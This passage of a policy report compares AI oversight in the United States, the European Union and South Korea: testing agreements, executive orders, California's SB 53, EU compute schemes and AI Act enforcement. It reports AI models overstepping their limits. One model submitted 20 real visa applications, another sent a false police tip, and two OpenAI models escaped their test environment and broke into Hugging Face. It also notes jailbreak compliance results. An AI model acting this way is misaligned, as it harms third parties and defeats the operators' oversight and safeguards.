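The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards and does not regulate companies.

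CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. In May 2026, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

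CAISI has published test results that companies can use to choose between AI products. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI needed no permission to run these tests because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

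The centre has since stopped publishing such reports, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

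The White House has also taken closer control of CAISI. Three senior CAISI officials were due to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told ABC News that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry.

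Both could happen. CAISI never had enforcement powers, so the change doesn't weaken enforcement, and a tester the president listens to may have more influence than one he ignores. But CAISI's findings are useful to outsiders only if they can trust them. Publishing the evaluations would answer much of the criticism, because other researchers could then check the results regardless of who the testers reported to.

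### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order sets out a procedure that starts with a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, on which officials set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

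A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before everyone else gets access.

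The 30 days therefore count back from the partners' access, not the public release. If a developer planned to give banks a model on 1 September and the public on 1 October, the government could start testing as early as 2 August. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

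An advantage of a capability threshold over a compute threshold is that it can cover a small model that is very good at hacking and leave out a huge one that is bad at it. But the benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen is not covered unless it is also good at hacking. The British institute tests for both dangers.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, lead the testing, and NIST has only a consulting role. The order gives access to "the Federal Government" without naming the agency that will run the tests. Reuters reports that CAISI plays a part. The order provides no new money to any of these agencies for the testing.

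None of them received the power to stop a release either. Under section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If testers conclude that a model is dangerous, they can tell the developer and try to persuade it to wait. The section does not prevent officials from using their existing powers under other laws, which became important ten days later.

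### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the details. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that industry partners would meet to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

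The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over the key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In early December, the framework therefore appeared to be in use but still secret.

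The government has a good reason to keep part of the testing process secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry American officials most. This justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not which agency runs the tests, how long they usually take, how many models have been tested or what happens when a model does badly.

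The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff already work with classified material, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, since none are public now. The outside checks would take extra time, which matters when the whole review may last only 30 days, but they would keep the sensitive tests secret.

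Secrecy also makes it very hard to tell whether the framework works. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. People outside government can't check for any of these problems. Companies can legally decline to take part, and a company that takes part but ignores a warning may face no public criticism, because the public never learns of the warning.

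Voluntary measures are not always optional in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), expected that review windows and a class of trusted partners could become requirements that companies feel obliged to meet. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, described the administration's current approach as, in effect, a system of approval before release. The dispute over British testing that autumn also showed that a request from the White House can be enough to make developers hold back a model.

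### The power officials did use

On 12 June Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time, for every customer. The Commerce Department had written to it under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The department told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

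So the government can take a frontier model off the market within a day, despite having no licensing system. But the directive was a poor substitute for a safety rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it. Other companies therefore could not learn from it what to avoid. The directive also targeted foreigners, although an American criminal can misuse a model just as easily.

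An analysis in Lawfare gives reasons to doubt that danger was the only motive. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had comparable cyber capabilities, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. If companies believe penalties depend on their relations with the administration, they will put effort into those relations as well as into safety.

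The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic released successors to both models in November. The episode has probably still strengthened the voluntary framework, because every developer now knows what officials can do to one that displeases them. But without published criteria, this threat encourages companies to obey whatever the White House asks, whether or not the request concerns safety.

### Self-regulation and its deadlines

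The administration's main reason for avoiding mandatory rules is economic. The executive order attributes American leadership in AI to talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and presents cooperation with companies as the way to secure government and private networks. When asked in September whether AI needed guardrails, Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

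Criminal law works against a person who uses AI to break into a bank, and the order tells prosecutors to prioritise such cases. It works much less well when a model does something its developer never intended, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional or knowing acts. Several such cases came to light that autumn. An Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice government form found the real one online and submitted 20 visa applications. Another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not notice until late September (Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

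On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord contains voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord and is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

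In early December the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The dates improve on the original promises because anyone can see whether a company has missed one. But the companies face no penalty for missing them, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

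*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation to set safety standards. American stockbrokers already have one, FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. It works because federal law makes most brokers join and a government agency supervises it. An AI version with voluntary membership would have no power over a developer that resigned.

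After the visa applications, the task force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Because no statute supports the demand, it has about the same legal force as the accord.

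About a week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The guidance is also voluntary, but its content is good. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards, even if no outsider is affected. The agencies also ask developers to report near misses, keep tamper-resistant logs and establish the cause before restarting a system. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help someone sue the company that wrote it, and agency guidance can't limit how courts use such reports.

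### California's SB 53

California's law places specific legal obligations on companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

The act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. An H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach that total, so training such a model would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly a year and a half. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. University laboratories and ordinary startups are well below both limits.

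A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, a danger that British pre-deployment testing largely misses.

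Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Who can act on a breach | Sanction |
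|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing framework | Early access to models with strong hacking skills | Nobody | None known |
| White House accord | Internal monitoring, outside audits, board reviews | Nobody | None |
| Federal demand for incident reports | Immediate disclosure and repair of harm | Unspecified | None specified |
| Export-control directive | Suspension of foreigners' access to two named models | Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
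| SB 53 | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

The weakest part of SB 53 is that each company writes its own framework. The state can punish a developer for breaking its promises but has little control over how demanding they are. A cautious company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The act also gives the state no right to test a model or delay its release. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity and the risk of repeated violations deter more than a single fine does.

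The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong cyber skills. OpenAI replied that it had complied, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it is unclear whether it has since taken any formal action under the act. The dispute shows that compliance can depend heavily on how a company words its own framework. Still, SB 53 turned what would otherwise have been a complaint about a broken promise into an allegation that OpenAI broke the law.

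The duty to report incidents under California's SB 53 is enforceable but narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic event, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The visa applications and the false police tip probably fall outside it. The federal definition of a control incident would cover much more, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. California could improve its law considerably by adopting the federal definition.

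The 15-day limit also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip in early October, soon after finding it, so most of the delay the police complained about came before discovery. A reporting deadline does little when a company fails to notice what its models are doing, unless the law also requires the company to monitor its models.

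### CalCompute and the other states

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research and for AI that benefits the public. The law would create a consortium of academics, labour representatives and others within the state's Government Operations Agency to plan the cluster, which would preferably be based at the University of California. The consortium would report to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

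However, this part of the act takes effect only once the legislature funds it, and SB 53 itself provided no money. It is unclear whether any later budget has. Even with funding, the consortium would first produce a plan, not supply GPUs, so CalCompute is barely at the announced stage.

The act covers both the cluster and the safety duties but does not connect them. Using CalCompute would not subject researchers to the safety duties, and they are very unlikely to come near 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers, which do have duties, don't need CalCompute. The combination makes more sense politically, since it let the bill's supporters offer something to universities and startups while regulating the largest companies.

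New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies can withdraw from the White House accord, which calls for auditors a year earlier, but they must follow the Illinois law as long as they do business in the state.

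Trump has opposed this kind of state regulation, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal statute would be the safest way for his administration to override them. But according to Hashim and colleagues, the three main frontier AI bills before Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

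The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and when. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent organisations to check the models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican among its sponsors, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developers themselves use them. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve.

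The SAFE AI Act would fill most of the gaps in the federal system, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, a long time at the current pace of AI development. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote. Trump could still veto the bill, and his administration has so far preferred to make requests of developers and keep export controls in reserve.

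## European Union: free supercomputer time and a regulator that can fine

The European Union's members buy supercomputers together and apply one law to general-purpose AI models. A startup in Lisbon can apply for free time on a supercomputer in Finland, and a developer that sells a model anywhere in the bloc is regulated by the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines, powers that the British, American and Indian institutes lack.

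### The AI Factories

The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a partnership between the EU, participating countries and industry that buys and runs supercomputers. Each of its AI Factories combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help users prepare data and run software. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and operating the supercomputer, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. The EU's share of the computing time depends on how much it paid.

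The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million, half of it from EuroHPC. It has around 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers deployed across Europe, 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas", which connect users in other countries to a Factory's machine. Some Factories started with an existing supercomputer, and others are waiting for a new one.

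According to LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer centre, AI startups and other small AI companies get free supercomputer time to develop new products, while other businesses can pay for it. EuroHPC JU (2025) presented rules that reserve up to 30% of the EU's share of time for this kind of industrial work. On a machine like JUPITER, that would be about 31 million GPU-hours a year.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* offers small companies three ways in.

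| Access mode | Intended users | Size of award | How EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Beginners who want to try the machines | Small | First come, first served, after a check of eligibility and technical fit that takes up to two working days |
| Fast Lane | Companies that already know how to use a supercomputer | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months | Approval within four working days |
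| Large Scale | Companies building larger models | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over at most a year | An expert group selects projects, with two cut-off dates a month |

The largest award in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* would run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. At $3 per GPU-hour, it is worth $150,000, which is a lot for a young company and enough to adapt an existing model, but far too little to compete with the leading developers. Sarvam's reported grant in India was about 360 times as large.

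Quick decisions are the scheme's best feature, because a startup may run out of money while it waits for reviewers. They also mean that nobody compares the merits of the smaller projects. That seems reasonable for a Playground award, but less so if Fast Lane fills up and a weak project gets computing time because it applied first. Companies that won certain grants from the European Innovation Council, which funds risky startups, skip the evaluation for Large Scale awards and go to the front of the queue. This avoids reviewing the same company twice, but it also gives free compute to firms that already have public money.

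Users have to report on how they used their supercomputer time. In an earlier call for AI projects, EuroHPC JU (2024) required a final report within three months of a project's end. Such a report can show whether the computing time produced results, but a company could write a good one without testing its model for dangerous abilities.

It is unclear how much of the reserved time small companies actually use. The EU has also not always known what its AI spending achieves. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, concluded that the Commission lacked the information and tools to coordinate AI investment with member states. The audit came before the AI Factories, but its criticism is still useful. If EuroHPC published the hours requested, awarded and consumed in each access mode, outsiders could see whether Europe is short of machines or of companies ready to use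 them. This matters much more now that the EU plans to buy time on much larger machines.

### Gigafactories on paper

In a 2025 proposal to the Council of the EU, the Commission argued for larger sites because even the biggest AI Factories, with up to 25,000 advanced processors, can develop only "middle-range" models. In February 2025 it announced €20 billion for up to five AI Gigafactories (Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*). Under early plans, each would have more than 100,000 processors.

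Companies responded with 76 expressions of interest and more than €230 billion of possible investment. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, warned that not all of it would materialise, according to Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*. An expression of interest costs almost nothing and does not commit a company to invest, so the €230 billion was a poor guide to how many companies would pay for a site.

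Regulation 2026/150 then gave the EU the legal basis it needed by widening EuroHPC's mandate to include Gigafactories. It took effect on 20 January 2026 (European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026)). Ten member states, including France and Germany, supported it but put their concerns about "several critical issues" on record with the Council of the EU. They wanted the right conditions in place before the call for bids. EuroHPC JU had hoped to open the call as early as February, but opened it on 30 July.

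The call covers up to seven Gigafactories in two groups, or lots. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives their sizes, and Verdict gives the maximum EU contribution to each.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of Gigafactories | Up to four | Up to three |
| Minimum size when complete | 75,000 processors | 100,000 processors |
| EU money for each, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
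| EU money for each, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| EU total for the lot | €2 billion | €3 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Member states must at least match the EU's €5 billion, bringing public money to the advertised €10 billion. Private investors are supposed to add €20 billion. But the EU has committed only the €1 billion for the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs governments' agreement. With matching national money, the firm public commitment is about €2 billion, a fifteenth of the advertised €30 billion total.

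A site could start small, because the first phase provides only a fifth of the EU money planned for it. If the next budget provides less than planned, Europe could end up with several centres well below the advertised size.

Regulation 2026/150 let the EU either help pay for the equipment or promise to buy computing time. The tender uses only the promise to buy. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, so if the host state buys the same amount and no more, public purchases cover about a third of that cost. In earlier guidance, EuroHPC spread the payments over five years and expected the contract to include penalties, or even termination, if a consortium failed to complete the publicly funded phases. These terms protect taxpayers better than an upfront grant would, because the state pays for computing time rather than construction.

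Buyers of the remaining capacity don't have to be European. Open Future points out that the tender allows large American cloud companies to become anchor customers, and that the services they provide from a Gigafactory may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. A Gigafactory could therefore install American chips and rent most of them to an American cloud company. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must present a plan for attracting more European ones over time, but they have little commercial reason to replace a reliable customer with many startups.

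There is a decent argument for accepting this at first. Idle GPUs lose value quickly, and India's experience shows that building ahead of demand can be expensive. A big tenant would keep the site solvent while European demand grows, and public buyers would still have their guaranteed share. But the argument is weak on sovereignty, the EU's main stated reason for building the sites.

### Gigafactories on the ground

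No Gigafactory existed in early December 2026. EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November for all bids. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving none (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC gave Lot 1 bidders until February so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). At least part of the Lot 1 delay was therefore due to governments that had not yet secured their funding.

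Some bidders were still settling their sites in the weeks before the December deadline. The Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for a proposed site at Móra la Nova about two weeks before the deadline (Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026)). Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint bid in mid-November. It would link sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia with a fourth in Sweden, but the partners had not yet chosen the Swedish location, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

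EuroHPC expects to pick the winning bids in early 2027 and wants the facilities running within 18 months, so the first Gigafactory might open in the second half of 2028, though Lot 1 will probably take longer. By 2028, the processors that bidders are pricing today will be two years old, but bidders who build in phases can buy newer ones later.

### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and come in two layers.

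The first layer covers nearly every general-purpose model on the EU market. A model's developer must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers of models with openly published weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model belongs in the second layer.

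The second layer covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it. This flexibility matters because developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of compute.

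Under Article 55, the developer of such a model has to:

- evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 69,000 hours to reach that threshold, somewhat more than the largest Fast Lane award. A company with a Large Scale award could therefore train a model from scratch and fall under the first layer. A company that only fine-tunes somebody else's model usually would not, because under the guidelines the modification must use at least about a third of the original training compute.

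The second layer of duties starts at 6.9 million chip-hours, far more than any ordinary startup award. All of JUPITER could do that much work in about 12 days, but EuroHPC divides the machine among many users. A Gigafactory with 100,000 similar chips could do it in three days. If a Gigafactory ever trains a frontier model for a European company, the EU will have subsidised a model that its own regulator must supervise. The company's duties would come from the AI Act, not the compute contract, so a competitor that paid full price would have the same ones.

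### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or which risks to look for. Independent experts filled in these details in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after consultations with companies, researchers and civil society. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

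Under the safety chapter, a developer writes down its method for managing risk, including the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and applies it to each model. The method must cover four dangers: offensive hacking, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on sale. It also has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

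OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The legal duties are the same whether or not a company signs the Code. The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow it, while companies that refused to sign can expect more questions. The Office can still investigate a signatory that breaks its promises.

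This is a better arrangement than the White House accord, which no statute supports. As in California, each developer still writes its own risk framework, but the AI Office can challenge one that is too lenient.

### The powers, and their first four months

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. All of the following powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

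| Article | What the AI Office can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 developers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand the access it needs | None announced |
| 93 | Tell a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Public warning only |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

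The Office would normally ask for information first, then test the model if the answers are inadequate or it suspects a systemic risk. It can then discuss a remedy with the developer before ordering one. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert it to a dangerous model. The system therefore provides a formal route from a worrying finding to an authority that can act on it, which Wählisch found missing elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, rightly treats the power to restrict access as a central part of the change, since a ban from a market of 450 million people could cost a developer more than a fine.

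The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, whereas the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and followed two tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The copyright questions were aimed particularly at companies that had avoided informal talks or had not published a summary of their training data. A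 misleading answer can itself lead to a fine, so the Office has leverage over companies before it has proved any other breach.

The requests came after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

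His complaint was fair, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but it is unclear whether it covered these models if OpenAI had not put them on the market. Even if it did, the Office could not yet issue fines. The same incident today would test the system much better, because the Office could demand the logs and check when the company knew.

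On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. A recall would work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights are already public.

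Four months is too short to judge a regulator by its fines, since large EU competition cases often take years. A better early test is whether the Office has the people to understand the answers it receives. The Commission has put the Office's staff at more than 125, but that includes lawyers, economists and policy officers, and it is unclear how many can test a frontier model. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, and in 2025 it sought outside contractors for safety evaluations in a tender worth about €9 million. Contractors can run tests, but they are less useful when a company's engineers dispute the result and the Office has to decide within days who is right.

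The Office also has new channels through which the public can complain, whistleblowers can report, and companies can flag problems in the models they build on. These may be as useful as the formal requests, because the Office won't know which documents to demand unless it knows what happened inside a laboratory.

### What the amendments delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The main delay is to the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

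The Omnibus did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models, and it made some rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent. Companies whose systems were already on the market in August had until the same date to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content.

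Another gap is that the original Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This matters less each month as customers move to newer models.

The AI Office can question OpenAI about a model, but many of the rules for an employer that uses the model to reject applicants do not apply yet. The national authorities that will enforce most of those rules are also behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

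### Do the rules drive developers away?

European companies have complained about the AI Act since before its main duties applied. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause key parts of it for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules made it harder to build AI in Europe and use it in industry. The Omnibus included some of what they wanted.

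The complaint has some merit. A European startup has to deal with the AI Act in its first market, while an American one can launch and earn money at home before it expands abroad. The maximum fine is also disproportionate for a small developer, because the limit is the higher of the two amounts. For a company with a turnover of €5 million, €15 million is three years' turnover. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, so the Office would be unlikely to ask for that much, but investors will notice the figure. Companies also have to pay lawyers well before they face any fine, and the fees are no lower for small companies.

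Lack of capital and compute explains more of Europe's shortage of frontier developers than the AI Act does, and the Gigafactory plan is based on that diagnosis. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, long after American companies had taken the lead, and the heaviest ones don't apply to anyone training below 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that can pay for millions of GPU-hours can usually afford to test the resulting model. Mistral signed the Code the same summer it asked for a pause, which suggests it found the duties tolerable. Meta withheld models from Europe because of a dispute over privacy law, not the AI Act.

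In return, the EU gets a right to information. The British and American institutes depend on agreements that companies can suspend or end, as the autumn's dispute over British testing showed. The AI Office can ask the same companies for documents and fine them if they refuse or mislead it. This power would not settle a direct conflict with Washington, but a company would have to weigh the White House's request against the risk to its European revenue.

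The right has limits that the Commission tends not to mention. The Act has no licensing step, so a developer can release a model before the AI Office has examined it. A model that a company uses only inside its own American laboratories may fall outside the Act. A document written by the developer also cannot replace an independent test. The British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026 without any legal powers, while the Office has not yet announced an evaluation under Article 92.

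Weakening the rules for the largest models would therefore be a mistake, because those rules cost European startups little and have only just begun to produce information. The EU could do more for small developers by capping their fines at a share of turnover and giving them standard forms for the first layer of duties. Funding more technical staff would help most. An extra 100 specialists at €150,000 each would cost €15 million a year, less than a sixth of what the EU has set aside for the first phase of a single Lot 1 Gigafactory.

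## South Korea: GPUs awarded by competition and an AI law with delayed fines

South Korea buys GPUs, places them in private data centres and lends them to applicants chosen by competition. It was the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government has promised not to impose fines in the first year.

### How the state lends its GPUs

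The first large purchase, in 2025, was of about 13,000 Nvidia GPUs for about ₩1.46 trillion ($1.1 billion). Three Korean cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, installed the GPUs and run them for the state. In return, they can use some of them for their own services, but the state owns the GPUs and bears the risk.

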